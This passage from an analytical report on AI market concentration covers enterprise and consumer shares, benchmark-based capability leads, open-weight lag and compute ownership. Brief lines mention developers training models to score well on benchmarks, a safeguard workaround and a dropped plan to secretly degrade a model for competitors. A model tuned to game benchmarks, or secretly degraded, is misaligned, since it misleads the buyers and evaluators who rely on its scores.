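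Ramp's economist warned against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader. Claude users were reporting outages and usage limits, OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks more cheaply, and switching cost almost nothing.

*OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in spending across more than 70,000 US companies. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives the two companies' shares in May as 41% and 39%. Both figures are about seven points above April's, too large a rise for one month, so Ramp probably revised its sample or method. The levels before and after May are therefore hard to compare, although the gap of about two points hardly changed.

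In October, Anthropic's lead in paying firms grew from 3.1 points to 4.2, but Kharazian found that token spending grew faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%). If spending on Anthropic is 1.8 times spending on OpenAI, as in Menlo's figures, OpenAI would need about three years to catch up at October's rates.

SpaceX, which sells the Grok models, may matter more. Kharazian argues that it is following Anthropic's path of a coding product first, then a popular agent that brings in businesses. Its 6.3% share of firms in October was not far below Anthropic's share in April 2025, a year before Anthropic took the lead. Anthropic's rise shows that a small share today does not rule out first place in 2027. But it is weak evidence that SpaceX will get there, because Ramp's data include only that one success and don't show how many companies stalled at 6%.

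The instability index doesn't work on these figures, for the same reason that the HHI doesn't: many firms pay more than one developer.

### Chatbots for consumers

Similarweb, which estimates traffic to websites, has the longest series for consumers. The table gives shares of worldwide visits to generative AI sites.

| Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 87.2% | 5.4% | – |
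| April 2025 | 77.6% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| December 2025 | 68.0% | 18.2% | about 2% |
| February 2026 | 61.7% | 24.4% | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | nearly 8% |
| May 2026 | 52.7% | – | – |
| October 2026 | 56.4% | – | – |

The rows up to April 2026 come from three articles in The Decoder, including *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* and *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reported the May figure. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gives the October figure.

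Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT lost about 24 percentage points of share, Gemini gained 19, Claude gained between 6 and 7, and DeepSeek lost 2. The instability index is about 26, higher than in any year of Menlo's enterprise series. The HHI fell from about 6,120 to about 3,690. Yet ChatGPT stayed in first place throughout, as it has since its launch, and ended with about twice Gemini's share. More share changed hands in the consumer market than in the enterprise market, but only the enterprise market changed leaders.

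ChatGPT also kept growing while its share fell. Visits to chatbot sites rose 70% in the year to May 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. ChatGPT's share of those visits dropped from 76.4% to 52.7%, so its own visits would have grown by roughly a sixth.

ChatGPT's two main challengers grew in different ways. In Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity*, Gemini's visits jump from September 2025, when Google was building it more deeply into search. Google could use its position in search to gain share in chatbots, which few newcomers can do. Claude's visits were almost flat until February 2026, then roughly doubled in each of the next two months. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that 45% of new users were still using Claude after six months, up from 25%, so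 curiosity alone does not explain the growth.

Web visits leave out a large part of consumer use. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from OECD.AI, notes that its Similarweb figures exclude phone apps and API use, and rely partly on a panel of internet users who may not be typical. Including apps can change the ranking of the smaller companies. Grok had about 3% of web visits in early 2026, but Fortune (2026) cites data from the analytics company Apptopia that give it 15.2% of the app market in January. ChatGPT's share of that market was 45.3%, down from 69.1% a year earlier.

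Measured in other units, ChatGPT's share ranges from less than half of the market to four-fifths of it. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported the fall in June. The figures come from the app analytics company Sensor Tower, and Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives them in more detail: 1.1 billion users (46.4%) for ChatGPT, 662 million (27.7%) for Gemini and 245 million (10.3%) for Claude. All three percentages imply the same total of about 2.4 billion, which must count a person once for every assistant they use. ChatGPT's share therefore falls whenever one of its users also tries Gemini, even if that person uses ChatGPT as much as before.

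Counting sessions corrects for this. The marketing agency Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Dividing by Sensor Tower's user numbers gives about 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and about 12 for each user of a rival. The comparison is rough because the two companies cover different months and different sets of chatbots, but it agrees with Similarweb's finding that ChatGPT's app has the largest proportion of users who return on any given day.

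ChatGPT's decline may also have stopped. Its share of web visits was almost four points higher in October than in May. Its weekly users rose by 200 million in two months to 1.2 billion, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes a report in the newsletter *Big Technology*. A lasting lead is therefore easier to argue for among consumers than among enterprises, though OpenAI earns much less from each user than Anthropic does from its large accounts.

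### Turnover among models and among companies

Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng provide the most detailed evidence on how quickly leaders change. They collected each model's token count, prices and providers from OpenRouter's public pages, including old copies from the Internet Archive. Their analysis of use covers January to December 2025 because earlier records have gaps and show small volumes. They added data on individual firms' use of Azure from July 2023 to June 2025, but Azure's most widely used closed models were OpenAI's, so the evidence about companies overtaking each other comes from OpenRouter alone.

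Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model usually stayed in first place for only a few months. The ten most used models of December 2025 had about 60% of all tokens that month, about 30% in September, and none in February, before any of them came out. The instability index from February to December, measured model by model, is at least 60.

The lead also passed between companies, with three holding it within twelve months. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens in early 2025 after releasing Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google overtook it with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 and held just above 40% by the middle of the year. DeepSeek peaked at 20%. In late August xAI, now part of SpaceX, took large shares from both Google and Anthropic with a single coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

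Demirer and colleagues warn against treating these shares as representative of the world market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. xAI's record suggests that a lead on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by editing one line of code, need not extend to other businesses. xAI led OpenRouter for part of 2025, but a year later only 4.1% of the firms in Ramp's data paid SpaceX.

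A company can also keep its lead while its models are replaced. Programmers on OpenRouter moved from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 and then to Claude 4, each time soon after the release. An analyst who counts models would see three leaders, although Anthropic made all of them. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took most of their use from earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on other developers. A company that replaces its own product every few months is defending its lead, so the short life of each model is not evidence against a lasting monopoly.

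The OECD measures turnover among the products on offer rather than in sales. Its economic frontier consists of the models that no cheaper model matches in quality. Suppose model A scores 90 and costs $10, B scores 80 and costs $2, and C scores 75 and costs $4. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is both better and cheaper. If a new model then scores 85 at $1.50, B drops off the frontier even though B has not changed.

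The OECD measures quality with an index of common benchmarks and price by what developers charge per token through their APIs. It counted eight developers on this quality-price frontier, up from two. They include large technology companies and specialised newcomers, from both the United States and China. Developers stay on the frontier for only a few months.

This is good evidence that rivals can produce a competitive model quickly, but weaker evidence about market leadership, because B's customers may stay for years after B leaves the frontier. The number of active language models also rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026, so any single model is likely to lose its place sooner. The OECD still expects the structural risks to competition to intensify despite the turnover.

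### How far the past is a guide

The enterprise series supports different conclusions depending on which years an analyst uses. Until 2025, share moved away from the leader, with OpenAI losing 16 points in one year and 7 in the next. In the latest year, 15 of the 19 points that changed hands went to Anthropic, which already led. A high instability index usually counts against monopoly, but in that year the shifts increased the leader's share.

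Menlo profits if Anthropic stays ahead, but according to 岳, its partner Deedy Das told reporters that no company's lead will be permanent while new models keep appearing. Das also said that the difficulty of building frontier models gives the top developers a huge advantage.

The record is also very short. The enterprise market has had one change of leader in about four years. If leaders lose first place at a constant average rate, this suggests a rate of 0.25 a year, which would give the current leader about an 8% chance of staying first continuously for ten years. But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.006 to 1.4 a year, so the ten-year chance could be anything from 94% to practically zero. The consumer market has had no change of leader, and its record doesn't give a more precise estimate.

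Another reason not to extrapolate is that OpenAI lost its lead in a much smaller market. Menlo puts total enterprise spending on deployed AI at $1.7 billion in 2023 and $176.8 billion in 2026, so a challenger must now win far more spending to take first place. Growth may also be slowing, as AI spending among Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October. When there is little new spending to compete for, a challenger can gain share only if existing customers switch.

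Slower growth would make the next two years more informative than the last four. If Anthropic kept more than half of API spending and Menlo's instability index dropped to around five, about what sampling noise alone would produce, the enterprise lead would begin to look durable. If the index stayed near 20 and Anthropic lost share, the market would be repeating the pattern of 2023 to 2025.

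## Measuring how far ahead the best model is

The capability lead directly measures how far ahead the leader's product is. Market share does not, because it depends on sales teams and contracts as well as quality.

Analysts measure the best model's lead with an index that combines many tests, rankings of what people prefer, the length of task a model can finish, and hand grading of real work. These methods often rank different models first.

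### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. Old and new models are often tested on different benchmarks, because a benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. To compare them, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

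The method works because some models have scores on several benchmarks, which show how hard each benchmark is. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and model B scores 40% on a hard one. A third model scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. A is about as strong as the third model and B is stronger, so B is ahead of A, even though they have no test in common and B's score is lower.

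Epoch's scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A model that scores 174 is 24 points above GPT-5, but that does not make it 16% better.

Epoch also recalculates the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and by November its score was 169. Comparisons should therefore use scores from the same version of the index.

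An index is only as reliable as the tests it includes. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. These scores are so close to the maximum that neither test can measure how far ahead of Astra a better model is. Some benchmarks also have flaws. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch rated three as flawed out of the four it had recently reviewed and could reach a verdict on.

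### Converting points into months

A gap in points is hard to interpret until it is compared with the normal pace of progress. Epoch fitted a straight line through every model that was the best available when it came out, starting in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year. For earlier models the pace was 6 points a year. The conversion is:

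months ahead = 12 × gap in points ÷ points per year

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 scored Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, at 174. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, the 5-point gap equals about 4.3 months of progress.

The lead in months depends on the assumed pace of progress. At the 15 points a year that Epoch AI estimated earlier, the same gap equals 4.0 months, and at the pace of the older models it would equal ten. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% range for a recent leading model extends about 3 points either side. If the errors in two such scores were independent, a measured lead of 5 points could really be between half a point and 9.5 points, or between under half a month and eight months. The true range is probably narrower, because the two models take many of the same tests and their scores share some of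 the error.

A second method compares the new model with the trend line instead of with its rival. Epoch's line is at about 168 on 9 November and reaches 174 in mid-April 2027, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months early. Part of this gap may come from recalculation, since Epoch drew the line from its 1 September data and some scores have gone up since then.

On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, which had led for eight days by the equivalent of more than four months of progress.

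Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The conversion measures how much progress separates two models on sale. It doesn't measure how long a rival needs to catch up, because the rival has usually started building its next model long before the leading one comes out. OpenAI, for example, spent more than eight days building GPT-6.2 Astra. On 9 November, Fable 5.2 was about four months ahead of OpenAI's best released model but hardly ahead of the one OpenAI was about to release.

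### Preference rankings and task length

Preference rankings avoid fixed tests. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is D points higher, voters should prefer it in this share of comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means that the model wins 64% of its comparisons, and a lead of 20 points means 53%.

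Voters see only a short exchange, so they can easily tell which answer is clearer but are unlikely to find a mistake deep in a contract or a large program. They may also vote for a tone they like. In September 2026, this ranking and two indexes gave three different results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. According to Improvado, a marketing software company, LMArena's ranking for agents had Fable ahead by less than the margin of error. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had them tied, and Epoch's index favoured Astra.

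METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is based on how long skilled people take. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours.

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the lead depends on the ratio between two models and not on the difference in hours:

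months ahead = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon ÷ shorter horizon)

Mozilla finds that the horizon of the best closed models, meaning the length of task they can handle, doubles every 5.5 months and is about 1.74 times that of the best open-weight models. A ratio of 1.74 equals 0.8 doublings, so the closed models lead by 4.4 months. If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight one can handle tasks of about seven hours.

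This measure shows which customers a lead matters to. A customer whose tasks take two hours can use either model, and only customers whose tasks fall between the two models' time horizons have a strong reason to pay for the better one. However, METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the horizons are based on a 50% success rate, which few businesses would accept.

### Grading real work by hand

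The most direct method is to give models real jobs and have people grade the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch did this with its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Six models attempted 11 tasks that required them to find the relevant background and use tools as an employee would. Staff graded the output against the standard they expect of human work.

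Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores miss what this test measures. Benchmarks usually compare a new model with older models rather than with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two companies' newer models scored 82% and 65% respectively. None of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor in analysing a data centre.

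OpenAI's best model had gained about 5 points on the index since October but nothing on tasks from Epoch's own work, while Anthropic's had gained on both. As a result, the two models were level on the index but 17 percentage points apart on the kind of work a customer might pay for.

An invented example shows what such a gap could be worth. An analyst needs ten hours to do a task alone, and each percentage point that a model leaves undone takes the same time to finish. A model that completes 65% of the task leaves 3.5 hours of work, and one that completes 82% leaves 1.8 hours. If the analyst costs $60 an hour, the better model saves $102 more per task. A buyer would pay a high premium for it even though the two models score the same on the index.

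The evidence for a gap of this size is weak. With only 11 tasks, an average gap of 17 points could come from three tasks on which Fable 5.2 did about 60 points better. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, and most companies buy AI for different work.

Two larger tests differ on the size of Fable 5's lead and rank GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in opposite orders. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human judges found a model's work on freelance projects, such as architecture and video, at least as good as a paid professional's. The rate was 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, so Fable 5's rate was two and a half times GPT-5.5's. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 is only 3.8 points, or about three months, ahead of GPT-5.5, which is a point ahead of Opus 4.8.

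OpenAI leads instead on GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The test has 206 tasks from 11 fields in which the firm expects advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but finds it weak at software engineering, and describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

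The weakness in software matters most in the enterprise market, where engineering teams spend the most. Lee found the same pattern in the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks. The overall index weights each field by its benchmarks, not by customer spending, so OpenAI could lead on it while Anthropic had the better product for the largest group of buyers.

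Price and speed also affect what a lead is worth. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 got the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, but took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average. The model used almost four times as many tokens as the median model. O’Shei concludes that it suits work that can run overnight, not products in which a person is waiting for an answer.

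In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks but considers it no better than Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Anthropic could therefore charge extra for its capability lead only on the hardest part of its customers' work.

### Who has held first place since GPT-4

Epoch publishes the release date and score of every model in the index, so anyone can work out which company led on any day. The table combines reasoning and non-reasoning models and lists each time the lead passed to a different company. The rows up to June 2026 use Epoch's data of 1 September. The last two use Lee's scores, Latent Space's launch date for GPT-6 Astra and Epoch's November newsletter.

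| First place from | Company and model | Margin over previous best | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
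| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 86 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | about 2 | 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | about 5 | level with OpenAI after 8 |

First place changed hands 11 times in under four years, compared with once in Menlo's enterprise series. OpenAI held it on 81% of the days up to 9 November 2026, Anthropic on 16% and Google on 3%. Before November, Anthropic and Google had taken first place a combined five times, and each time OpenAI took it back within three months.

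Most of these changes were close. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, when Epoch's 90% range for each model was several points wide. An analyst could treat any margin under about 2 points as a tie. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in October.

Recalculating the scores can also change which model led in the past. In the version that Epoch AI used to study open-weight models in spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, which would have put Google in the lead for two weeks from 19 February. In the September version, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 and never led.

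The time rivals took to match each new leading model is a more useful measure for judging monopoly. After OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, another company took 126 days to release a model that scored at least as high. For OpenAI's next three leading models, the wait was 112, 96 and 47 days. For GPT-6 Astra it was at most 50 days. Fable 5 stayed ahead for 86 days and Fable 5.2 for about eight. These leads are getting shorter, but they should be getting longer if one company were pulling away.

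First place on the index also does not guarantee first place in sales. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led the index on all but 39 days, yet it lost the enterprise market to Anthropic. Likely reasons are Anthropic's strength in coding and the small size of most gaps on the index. Several of OpenAI's leading entries were also Pro versions, which are slower and more expensive than the models most customers use. Without the Pro versions, the order of companies in the table would be the same, but Fable 5 would have taken first place by 3.8 points instead of 0.8.

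A model can also rank first on the index when nobody can buy it. The news digest *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported that Anthropic removed access to Fable 5 for all users shortly after its June release, while the company negotiated with the US government over a way around the model's safeguards.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight model shows how long a developer can sell a given level of quality before a free equivalent exists.

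Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, a comparison from 3 December, measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, and finds when a closed model on public sale first reached it. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

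Open models' lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the 93-day lag in December is for the same model, measured 29 days later. To see whether open models are catching up, an analyst should compare lags on the day of release. Raschka gives lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, which show no clear trend.

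Extrapolating a short trend can go badly wrong. In *Prediction*, a blog post from June 2026, Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index and predicted that it would reach zero on 3 December, but Raschka published his figure of 93 days on that date. A similar forecast from Mozilla's figures would have open models catching up in about 11 months, because their time horizon doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5.

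Epoch's method accounts for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months, or six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score.

The average gap was 8 points, or almost seven months at the trend rate of 14 points a year. One reason for the difference is that the frontier rose faster than the trend that spring, at about 18 points a year between December and April. The conversion formula therefore gives only a first estimate, and counting the lag from actual release dates is better when the data exist.

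| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR time horizon | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
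| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows come from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. Open models do worse on the private ones. Epoch mentions the same pattern and suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. The figure for private benchmarks is probably closer to what a customer would notice, since a customer's own tasks are not in any public test.

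Even a ten-month lead over open models is short for a company that hopes to hold a monopoly for many years. But a short lead does not prove that open models could replace the leader. Some of them may owe part of their quality to distillation, and those would fall further behind if leading developers stopped selling access to their best models.

### Models that developers have not released

All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low. Its database lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated May 2026, as "unreleased" and gives no score for it.

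Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. As of 16 June 2026, it scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 88.6%. The public models therefore understated what Anthropic could do in software until Fable 5 came out with 95.0%.

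Different release schedules can make one developer look ahead when it isn't. Suppose two developers finish equally strong models on the same day, but one releases its model after a month and the other after four months. At 14 points a year, each extra month of delay adds about 1.2 points to the apparent gap, so the slower developer looks 3.5 points behind for three months. If the slower developer's model were the stronger one, the index would show the wrong leader.

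A hidden lead would matter most if a developer used its best model mainly for automated AI research. Its public models might stay level with its rivals' for a year while its internal ones moved further ahead. The shrinking gaps in the table are therefore good evidence about the products on sale but weaker evidence about the developers themselves.

Developers could close most of this gap in the data by disclosing a few facts:

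- **The date on which staff first used a model.** If developers published it with each release, analysts could compare models by that date and remove the effect of different delays.
- **The score of the best internal model.** An outside evaluator could test it every three months on the same private tasks for every developer.
- **Whether the model on sale is the one that was tested.** Anthropic had planned to reduce Fable 5's performance secretly for people using it to develop competing AI, and dropped the plan before it withdrew the model.
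- **The cost and settings behind a score.** A top result at $26 a task is a different product from the same result at $2.

Developers have reason to resist the second item, because an internal score shows rivals how far behind they are. They could give the score to the evaluator in confidence and allow publication three months later. At the current trend, scores would rise by about 3.5 points in that time, so the published score would still be recent enough to show whether one company's internal lead is growing.

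## Measuring who controls computing power and capital

A rival that wants to match the best model needs chips both to train its own and to run it for customers. Training adjusts the model's parameters over weeks or months, after many smaller experiments. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes computing power for every token a customer buys.

Developing new models and serving customers require the same chips. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer that runs short of chips must slow work on its next model or limit how much customers can use its current ones. Control of compute could therefore protect a developer's lead even after rivals have learned how to build an equally good model.

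### Chips, megawatts and dollars

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit calculations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many calculations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Companies more often disclose electrical power. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, assuming that OpenAI's new capacity each year contains the same mix of chips as Nvidia sold, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Computing capacity grew 17-fold while power grew about 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Comparing developers by megawatts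 therefore understates the capacity of those with newer chips. Analysts also need to check whether a company is reporting the rated power of its chips or the power drawn by the whole data centre, which is about twice as high.

A developer's spending is an imperfect measure of its computing power, because the same capacity costs more on a short contract than on a long one. One developer can therefore spend more than another and get fewer chips.

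H100-equivalents can also understate how many customers a developer with the newest chips can serve. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing power, measured in 8-bit calculations, grew 2.6-fold.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The published amounts and shares imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, which the table uses to fill in the remaining figures.

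| Company | Owned, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Used by its frontier developer (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | 1.58 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | – |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12% | – |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% | 1.00 |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | – |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 | just over 5% | – |
| SpaceX | about 0.6 | 3% | 0.62 |
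| OpenAI | very little | – | 1.74 |
| Anthropic | very little | – | 1.19 |

The owners' shares give an HHI of about 1,200, so ownership of compute is much less concentrated than enterprise spending on models.

The estimates of use have wide ranges. Google DeepMind may have used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so either it or OpenAI may have led. But Epoch considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI at the time.

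The five developers in the last column together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of the total. The other 70% runs cloud services, advertising systems, search features and smaller companies' models, or is still on its way into data centres. In an earlier analysis that counted only chips in operation, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers' combined share was probably under half and expected it to rise.

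Google has the largest reserve of chips. DeepMind used about a third of Google's chips, and Google could give it more by renting out fewer. To get more, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to find a supplier with spare capacity.

These figures also weaken the claim that compute decides who wins, though Pejic writes that cash often translates linearly into model quality. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute but, by Menlo's estimate, a larger share of enterprise API spending. Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic but little influence in the market. Developers need a great deal of compute to compete at the frontier, but the one with the most has not always led.

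### Nvidia's chips and Google's own

Most owners of computing power buy their chips from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Nvidia has good reason to supply competing developers, because a single dominant buyer could bargain harder over price.

Unlike the other big owners, Google gets about three-quarters of its compute from TPUs that it designs itself. Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, doubled its shipments of TPU compute between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart. Google can therefore expand without paying Nvidia's profit margin on most of its chips.

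OpenAI runs mainly on Nvidia chips. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the software that assigns each of Anthropic's jobs to a type of chip, which took years to build. This software makes Anthropic less dependent on any single chip designer, although Google and Amazon also rent data-centre capacity to Anthropic and sell rival models.

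### Landlords that sell rival models

Anthropic leads in spending by enterprise customers but rents nearly all its compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all offer their own models. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI opened in 2024.

A company that rents computing power to an AI developer can hurt the developer without cutting off its access. The supplier can reserve the newest chips for its own models, refuse extra capacity when the developer's sales jump, or raise prices when the contract is renewed. It can also tell from the developer's orders how fast the developer is growing. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers might put their own needs first and use what they learn to compete with it, Forlini reports.

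Control of computing power and capital depends heavily on Anthropic's contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out their terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended amounts.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach by Google |
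| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft these minimums even if it uses less, though it pays only as they deliver the capacity.

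Anthropic's contract with SpaceX gives a rival the most leverage. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, it costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion. SpaceX could withdraw capacity on that scale with three months' notice, and its Grok models compete with Anthropic's for the same business customers.

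SpaceX would lose a large share of its revenue by doing so. In *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter analysis of the filing, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes that one unnamed customer provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. If the payments rise to $9.3 billion a quarter and SpaceX's other revenue stays the same, Anthropic will provide about half of the total.

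### What the landlords' stakes imply

The contracts cap Google's stake in Anthropic at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, though each investor can waive its own cap. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

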